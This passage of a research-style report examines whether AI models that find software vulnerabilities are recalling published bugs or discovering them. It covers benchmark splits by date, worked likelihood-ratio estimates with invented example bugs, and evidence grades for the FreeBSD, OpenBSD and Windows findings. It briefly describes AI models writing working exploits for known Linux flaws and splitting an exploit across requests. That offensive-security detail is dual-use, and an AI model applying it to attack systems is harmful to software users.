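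| Model | F1, all public code (100) | F1, CVE before 2023 (81) | F1, CVE from 2023 on (19) | F1, private code (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Every model scored lower on the newer CVEs, but this is weak evidence of recall because the split by year does not match the models' training cutoffs. Only one of the 19 newer CVEs dates from 2024, so almost all of them were public before the Claude models' cutoffs in April and October 2024. The other models have cutoffs in October or November 2023, so many of the 2023 CVEs probably predate those too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11-point drop shows how much a score can differ between two groups of bugs that both predate the cutoff. The researchers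 call this part of the study inconclusive.

The tasks in the two studies explain part of the disagreement. *Calibration Without Comprehension* asked models whether pieces of Linux kernel code were vulnerable, and several models gave nearly the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 96.1% of the vulnerable samples from before 2025 but only 4.5% of the repaired ones, because it called almost everything vulnerable. A model that answers this way gains little from remembering a CVE. On average, the eight models scored 44.3% on samples from before 2025 and 44.7% on those from 2025. The models in the Java study did well enough at their task that their scores could drop on newer samples.

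The two studies also tested different kinds of exposure. *Calibration Without Comprehension* tested whether fine-tuning on public vulnerability datasets helped models with the CVEs in those datasets. Dozono and colleagues compared code that models had probably been trained on with code they had not. Even a model that was never trained on text about a particular bug may have learned a public project's structure and conventions.

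The public and private bugs also differ. The public vulnerabilities that Dozono and colleagues classed as access-control problems are all path traversal, in which an attacker uses a name containing `..` to reach files outside the intended folder. The 25 private Teamscale bugs in that class may include other mistakes, such as missing permission checks, which look quite different in code. GPT-4o's F1 score on access-control problems fell from 0.80 on the public bugs to 0.45 on the private ones. On injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as commands, it rose slightly from 0.63 to 0.67. If remembering public bugs gave the model a general benefit, it should have scored lower on the private bugs in both classes, although the injection comparison is weak because it includes only 10 private bugs.

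The two results are therefore compatible. The 20-point gap is good reason to doubt that scores on public code will carry over to a company's private code. Some of the gap may come from familiarity with the projects and some from harder bugs in a single commercial program, so it does not measure recall.

### Other differences between older and newer bugs

Any comparison based on dates assumes that the older and newer bugs are otherwise similar. *Patch-to-PoC* shows how much the mix of bugs can matter. XHigh triggered 29.2% of race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, and 64.5% of other bugs. If race conditions made up 10% of the older group and 50% of the newer one, a model with those success rates would score about 61% on the older group and 47% on the newer one, even if it recalled none of the bugs. In the study, race conditions made up nearly equal shares of the two groups,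 at 24.1% and 23.8%, which makes its comparison more trustworthy.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark for repairing Linux kernel crashes, compares older and newer bugs by the part of the kernel affected and the size of the fix. Fixes of one to five lines made up 42% of the older group and 47% of the newer one. These checks are useful, but two bugs with five-line fixes can still differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

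Differences in difficulty between older and newer bugs can also hide recall. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested eight models on a sample of 200 Java methods and compared each model's F1 on the whole sample with its F1 on the part linked to CVEs published after its cutoff. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on the whole sample and 0.528 on the newer part, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.444 and 0.480. Recall cannot explain a better result on newer bugs. The paper suggests that the older ones were harder, in which case recall could still have helped, but too little to show in the scores. A similar problem may affect bugs from 2026. AI tools found many of them, so the newer group may contain more bugs of the kind that models are good at finding.

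A model's familiarity with a project can look like recall of a bug. *CVE-Factory* (2026) found that models were worse at repairing vulnerabilities published after the models' release. It concluded from the logs that the models knew the older projects better and found the right place in the code faster, though they might not have memorised the fixes. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for older vulnerabilities and 10.3 for newer ones. Such familiarity still comes from training data, but it would not help the model in a new project.

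Wrong dates usually make recall harder to detect. Suppose a model finds 30% of the bugs from before its true cutoff and 20% of those from after it, but a quarter of the bugs labeled as newer are really older. Its success rate on the group labeled as newer would be 22.5%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7.5. Bugs can easily be mislabeled this way when researchers have to guess the cutoff. For example, the Qwen3 technical report gives no exact date, so *Calibration Without Comprehension* inferred one from the model's release. When a developer gives only a month, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* removes bugs published in that month, which loses some data but avoids part of the error.

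A bug may also become public before it receives a CVE. Suppose the invented Tarnbox flaw received a CVE in September 2026. A comparison by CVE date would put it after Example-5's cutoff of May 31, even though the fix had been public since March 9. Researchers should instead use the date of the earliest public report or fix. Even that date can be too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model's developer may have private access to material before it becomes public.

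Finally, a newly disclosed flaw can closely resemble an old one. FreeBSD disclosed CVE-2026-4747 in March 2026, so a date comparison would count it as new to any model with a 2025 cutoff. But MIT's description of a nearly identical flaw had been public since 2007. A time split tests whether the model recalls the listed bugs, but it cannot rule out that the model applied what it learned from similar ones.

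### Benchmarks that use only recent disclosures

Some benchmarks leave out the older group. AI Beat (2026) describes N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, which tests each model only on vulnerabilities disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. This is meant to keep recall from inflating the score, but without an older group for comparison, the benchmark cannot measure how much recall helps.

A model may have seen a bug in training even if the bug was disclosed after the stated cutoff. The developers may have fixed it silently before disclosing it, or the model's post-training may have used text newer than the cutoff. AI Beat therefore goes too far in saying that the model could not have seen such a bug. Counting only bugs disclosed after the cutoff does remove the most obvious source of recall, a public advisory in the pretraining data.

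Later models can also train on a set of bugs that was recent when it was collected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends collecting new tasks continuously and deciding separately for each model which ones are eligible. Keeping the dates with every result lets researchers recalculate the before-and-after split if a developer later corrects a cutoff.

Another option is to keep the older bugs and report them differently. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can attack particular versions of mobile apps. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with a flaw in ownCloud, CVE-2023-49105, that had been public for more than two years before the model's training cutoff. *MobileCybench* counts this as a successful attack but not as a new discovery. It also notes a drawback of testing particular versions: the older the version, the more of its bugs are likely to be public already.

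### Code written after the model's release

A bug in code newer than the model is stronger evidence that the model did not already know of it than an old bug disclosed after the training cutoff. If the faulty code did not exist when the developer released the model's weights, no text about the bug could have been in the training data, including the post-training data. This rules out private reports and silent fixes as well as public advisories, even if the finder did not search for them thoroughly.

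Suppose Example-5, whose weights came out on July 14, 2026, finds four bugs while working offline:

| Bug | Faulty code first written | First known report or fix | What the dates rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2012 | 2024 | Nothing |
| B | 2012 | September 2026 | Recall of the known report or fix, but not of an earlier one that the search missed |
| C | August 2026 | September 2026 | Recall of this bug from any text |
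| D | 2015, in another project; copied into this one in August 2026 | September 2026 | Recall of a report about this project, but not about the original code |

Bugs C and D could look identical in the project's history, because both have an introducing commit from August 2026. But code can be older than the commit that added it to a project. FreeBSD's kernel version of RPCSEC_GSS, for example, arrived in 2008 but came from a Michigan file that dated back to 2002. The finder therefore has to search for earlier copies of the code before calling it new. Programmers may also share a change for review months before the project accepts it, so the relevant date is when the code first existed anywhere.

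Kim and colleagues say they can move DeepBinary to a Windows build from after a model's cutoff, but a new build of closed-source software can consist mostly of functions that are years old. Comparing builds, as WinDiffer does to find fixes, could identify functions that first appeared after the model's release. Bugs in those functions would be the most useful for testing discovery, though the comparison would still have to exclude old functions that Microsoft had only moved or renamed.

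Transfer is still possible with new code, because a programmer can repeat a famous mistake. Dozono and colleagues add that programmers now write much of their code with AI assistants, so new code may closely resemble what models saw in training.

Bugs may also be easier to find in new code, because fuzzers and human reviewers have had years to remove the simple ones from old code but may not yet have looked at a function written last month. A model that finds many bugs in new code can find bugs without recalling them. That makes it more plausible that it found a 20-year-old bug without recall, but only if the old bug is about as hard to find as the new ones.

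## Combining the evidence and wording the claim

Most announced bugs are in code older than the model, so dates alone cannot rule out that the model recalled the bug. The finder has to combine several pieces of partial evidence and claim no more than they support.

### Ranking the evidence

This table lists evidence that a model did not recall a bug, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
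|---|---|---|
| A search of the CVE catalogue finds nothing | An entry that matches the search terms | Silent fixes, blog posts and entries that are not out yet |
| The maintainers accept the report as new | An earlier report that they remember | Public text that they never saw |
| The model still finds the bug after the finder renames everything in the code | Dependence on the familiar names | Memory of the code's layout or of a plain-English description |
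| The model cannot describe the bug without the code | Memory that the finder's questions can trigger | Memory that only the code triggers |
| A full search, including every branch and related projects, finds nothing from before the release of the weights | Most public sources | Private text, deleted pages and mistakes in the search |
| A model released before the first public text finds the bug offline | The idea that a model needs that text | The possibility that the newer model used it anyway |
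| The faulty code did not exist when the developer released the weights | Recall of this bug from any text | Transfer from a similar bug |

The full search ranks above the two tests on the model because a miss in either test is weak evidence.

None of this evidence rules out that the model looked up the bug during the run that found it. The finder needs a log of an offline run in a clean workspace to rule that out.

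A single piece of evidence can be enough to show that the model recalled the vulnerability. If its output contains a detail from an old report that it could not have read during the run, that detail outweighs many database searches that found nothing.

### A worked calculation

Likelihood ratios can combine test results. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if the model recalled the bug, divided by its probability if the model did not. Multiplying the odds of recall by this ratio gives the updated odds.

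In an invented example, a researcher searches thoroughly for earlier reports of the Fernleaf bug, finds none, and puts the chance that Example-4 recalled the bug at 20%. The odds of recall are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Example-4 next fails a closed-book probe but still finds the bug after the researcher renames the functions and variables.

| Result | Probability if recalled | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds of recall | Chance of recall |
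|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Fails the closed-book probe | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |
| Finds the bug in renamed code | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 8% |

The other 92% includes transfer as well as inference from the code, because neither test can tell them apart.

The second test would have been more informative if Example-4 had missed the renamed bug. The ratio would then have been 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4, and the chance of recall would have risen from 11% to 33%.

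### Where the numbers come from

The final estimate depends heavily on the starting estimate, or prior. With the same two results, a prior of 5% would fall to about 2%, but a prior of 80% would fall only to 57%. A finder who knows of a public fix from well before the training cutoff should start with a high prior.

Studies of many bugs give a rough guide to the prior. For Windows, Kim and colleagues estimated that at most 11% of findings could reflect a public update, but that limit may be too low for an open-source project like Fernleaf. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tested eight open code models and found that memorisation gave them little advantage on CVEFixes, a collection of real vulnerability fixes. This supports a fairly low prior, although results for security tasks varied widely and larger models may memorise more.

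The finder can estimate how often a model with no memory of a bug would fail the closed-book probe by asking the model about bugs newer than its weights. In Jiang and colleagues' probes, GPT-5.4 named 21.1% of the faulty functions without the code or the issue number. If all of those correct answers were guesses, a model with no memory of the bugs would fail about 79% of the time, close to the 0.8 in the example.

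The 0.4 is harder to estimate. The finder needs older bugs that the model remembers and that received about as much public attention as the Fernleaf bug would have. Famous bugs would make the probe look more sensitive than it is.

The 0.9 for renaming allows for models that lose track of the code when the names change. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), GPT-4o's success at predicting program results fell from 76.6% to 70.2% under one renaming scheme, although the new names did not affect those results. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that renaming seemed to mislead some models searching for vulnerabilities in the OWASP Benchmark.

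Both results are ambiguous, because the models may have seen the original programs in training. *When Names Disappear* suggests that names may act as "access keys" to memorised answers. Planting flaws in new code avoids this problem. In the invented test of Example-5, the model kept 30 of its 33 detections of the planted flaw (about 91%) after the changes.

### Tests that miss the same memory

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tests are independent, both among models that recalled the bug and among those that did not. Within each group, models that fail the probe should be no more likely than the others to survive renaming.

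That assumption is doubtful here because both tests depend on names. If Example-4 has memorized the layout of the faulty code but doesn't connect it with the function's name, a question that gives only the name won't reveal the memorization, and neither will renaming the function.

In the extreme case, every model that recalls the bug but fails the probe also survives renaming. The probability of both results given recall is then 0.4 instead of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Without recall, it is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The combined ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.72, or 0.56, so the chance of recall is 12% instead of 8%.

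Repeating one test makes the error much worse, because if a question can't trigger the model's memory, asking it again won't help. A finder who asked the same question ten times and multiplied by 0.5 for each miss would wrongly lower the estimated chance of recall from 20% to 0.02%. Empty searches of several vulnerability databases may not be independent evidence either, because many databases copy the CVE catalogue.

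The finder can avoid the problem by running both tests on the same set of control bugs and counting how often the two results occur together. If there are too few controls for this, it is safer to use only the more informative test. Anyone who publishes the final percentage should also publish the inputs, because readers may take a figure like "8%" for a measurement even when it is mostly judgement.

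### A scale of claims

Most announcements don't need a percentage. Five standard claims cover most cases:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed recall | Before analysing the faulty code, the model gave a detail from an earlier report of the same bug. The report was not in its workspace, and the run was offline. | "The model recalled this bug. It cited a 2024 report that it had no access to during the run." |
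| Probable prior exposure | Text that describes, fixes or closely resembles the bug was public well before the training cutoff, in a place that AI developers usually collect from. | "A fix had been public for two years before the model's training cutoff. The model had probably seen it, but we do not know whether it used it." |
| Transfer from a similar bug | The log shows the model using a particular similar bug to find this one. | "The model found this bug by following up an earlier fix in the same project." |
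| No prior exposure found | A full search, including related code, found nothing. The run was offline in a clean workspace, and the model failed a closed-book probe that had working controls. | "We searched the sources listed below on September 10, 2026, and found no earlier description or fix of this bug or a close relative. The model ran offline." |
| Exposure excluded by date | The faulty code did not exist anywhere when the developer released the exact weights, and the run was offline. | "The faulty code is a month newer than the model's weights, so the model cannot have learned of this bug in training." |

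Two claims can apply to one bug. If a model found a flaw in code written last week by recognising a famous mistake, the code's date would rule out exposure to that particular bug, and the discovery would also be an example of transfer.

If the evidence meets none of these minimums, the finder should report only the checks, for example "We found no CVE for this bug." "Novel" and "zero-day" are best avoided unless the announcement also states who did not know of the bug. "Unknown to the maintainers on September 5" is more precise.

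An announcement should also separate finding a bug from exploiting it. flyingpenguin reports that Carlini regarded exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, not finding it, as the main achievement in Anthropic's launch post. Carlini and colleagues explain that the exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions and data but had only 200 usable bytes per request, so Mythos Preview split it across six requests. Reading about MIT's 2007 flaw would have helped much more with finding the bug than with building this exploit.

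### The survey's evidence grades

Lbath and colleagues grade published results in AI vulnerability research by who supports them:

- **E1:** The organisation that built the system reports the result.
- **E2:** The report includes details that others can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs.
- **E3:** An independent party confirms the result.

A separate scale, from C0 to C3, rates how many of a system's results are correct. At C0, most are wrong. At C3, the system matches an expert's accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years.

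Neither scale measures prior exposure. If an independent company confirmed the invented Tarnbox flaw, the result would be rated E3, even though a fix had been public for five months. The survey defines discovery as finding real vulnerabilities "without being pointed to a candidate", but a remembered advisory can point a model to a bug as effectively as a person can.

Claude Mythos Preview received C3, the highest correctness grade, partly because independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. This is strong evidence that the bugs are real, but it doesn't show that they were unknown to the model. People have written most about the code they have studied for years, so the model may have learned about the bugs from that writing.

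Reporting the two kinds of grade together, for example as "E3, probable prior exposure", lets researchers check how much a conclusion depends on weaker evidence. When Lbath and colleagues left out E1 results, their date for when AI agents could find vulnerabilities without human help moved from June to August 2025. To check the effect of possible exposure, Kim and colleagues removed the 27 findings that could reflect a public update, and only two of the seven models changed rank.

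### The FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Windows findings

CVE-2026-4747 is a case of probable prior exposure because of the nearly identical flaw in MIT Kerberos. Claiming transfer would require the transcript. A fair claim would be: "Claude found a flaw that FreeBSD had not fixed. Claude had probably been trained on text about a nearly identical flaw in MIT Kerberos, but nothing published shows whether it used that text."

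The OpenBSD bug comes closer to "no prior exposure found", although the same function had an earlier public flaw. Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, showed that an attacker could make the list of holes so long that processing it overloaded the machine. OpenBSD fixed this by limiting the list to 128 holes. That limit would not stop the 2026 bug, which needs only one hole, so they are two separate bugs under the one-fix test.

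Related code is a better reason for caution. The patch from OpenBSD (2026) makes the kernel ignore a range that starts before the first unacknowledged byte. FreeBSD's SACK code, in a copy hosted by the University of Waterloo, already has a similar check. A FreeBSD commit from April 2005, archived at code.fizz.buzz, also describes the original version of another SACK function as "OpenBSD derived".

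A model that had learned FreeBSD's code could have detected that OpenBSD lacked the check, but it would still have had to work out why that was dangerous. A fair claim would be "We found no earlier description of this bug, but related public code contained the missing check." To meet the full standard for "no prior exposure found", Anthropic would need to publish the transcript and the results of a closed-book probe.

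The dates of the 27 flagged Windows findings show only that exposure was possible. For the other 221, a suitable claim is "No public update had fixed this bug by the model's training cutoff." The broader claim "no prior exposure found" is not justified, because Kim and colleagues checked the dates of updates but did not search for older articles about each bug. None of the findings qualifies for "exposure excluded by date", because the Windows build is older than the models.

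### Does it matter whether the model remembered?

Some people think the distinction has little practical importance, because an attacker who breaks into a server does the same damage whether the model remembered the flaw or worked it out. Carlini and colleagues note that much real-world harm comes from n-days. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon estimate that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

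Human experts also rely on what they have seen before. Carlini and colleagues write that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities "reuse known vulnerability classes too". *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that most flaws found each year are variants of known patterns, and that researchers often deliberately look for them.

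In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that models already contain the full library of documented bug classes. Finding a vulnerability then means matching code to a known class and working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Willison (2026) summarizes this as "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force". On this view, knowledge and reasoning are parts of the same skill, so it makes little sense to credit a model only for the reasoning.

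This is a good defence of transfer, since a person who recognises a familiar mistake in unfamiliar code has discovered a bug, but it is a poor defence of recall, because copying an old advisory is not a discovery even if the bug is still there.

The harm from recall is also more limited. A model that can only recall bugs gives attackers flaws that somebody has already described, and defenders can find those descriptions too. Applying existing fixes to every copy of the code would remove much of the danger, but it would not protect against a model that can find flaws nobody has described.

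Those who think the distinction matters mainly want to predict what models will do next. NCC Group's *Teaching the Mapmakers* points out that AI security tools learn from vulnerabilities that people have found, named and published, which are not a representative sample of all vulnerabilities. A model could do very well on familiar kinds of flaw and still miss kinds that people rarely find or write about.

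How long the surge in vulnerability reports lasts may also depend on whether models recall bugs or infer them from the code. Some practitioners expect it to end once models have searched existing code. If the models mostly recall bugs, the surge should end when they run out of documented bugs that nobody has fixed. If they infer bugs, it could last as long as undiscovered bugs remain. The number of new CVE records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, with no sign of slowing. This growth doesn't show which explanation is right, since a large backlog of documented bugs could also take years to clear.

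AI companies also set thresholds for cyber capability, which determine the safeguards a model needs before release. According to Lbath and colleagues, the companies mostly rely on their own evaluations to assess whether a model has reached them. If a model reaches a threshold by remembering the test bugs, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against software with no documented flaws.

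### Decisions that depend on the answer

| Decision | Does it depend on how the model found the bug? |
|---|---|
| Whether to fix the bug | No. Users are equally exposed either way. |
| Whether to keep the report secret until a fix is ready | No. It depends on whether a description is already public and how easily others could find the bug. |
| Whether to pay the finder a reward | Usually not. It depends on whether the vendor already knew. |
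| Where to search next | Yes. Recall suggests checking old reports for other unfixed bugs, and transfer suggests checking code with a similar design. |
| Whether to use the model on private code | Yes. Recall of public bugs is no help there. |
| How many more bugs to expect | Yes. Recall runs out sooner. |
| Which safeguards a model needs before release | Partly. Known bugs can do serious harm, but a model that can find undescribed ones needs stronger safeguards. |

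When the evidence is unclear, the cautious assumption depends on the decision. A company choosing a model to scan its private code should assume that the model's public successes involved some recall until it performs well on code it cannot have seen. A developer deciding on safeguards should assume that those successes involved no recall, because a 50% chance that the model recalled its most impressive finding still leaves a 50% chance that it can find such bugs without having read about them.
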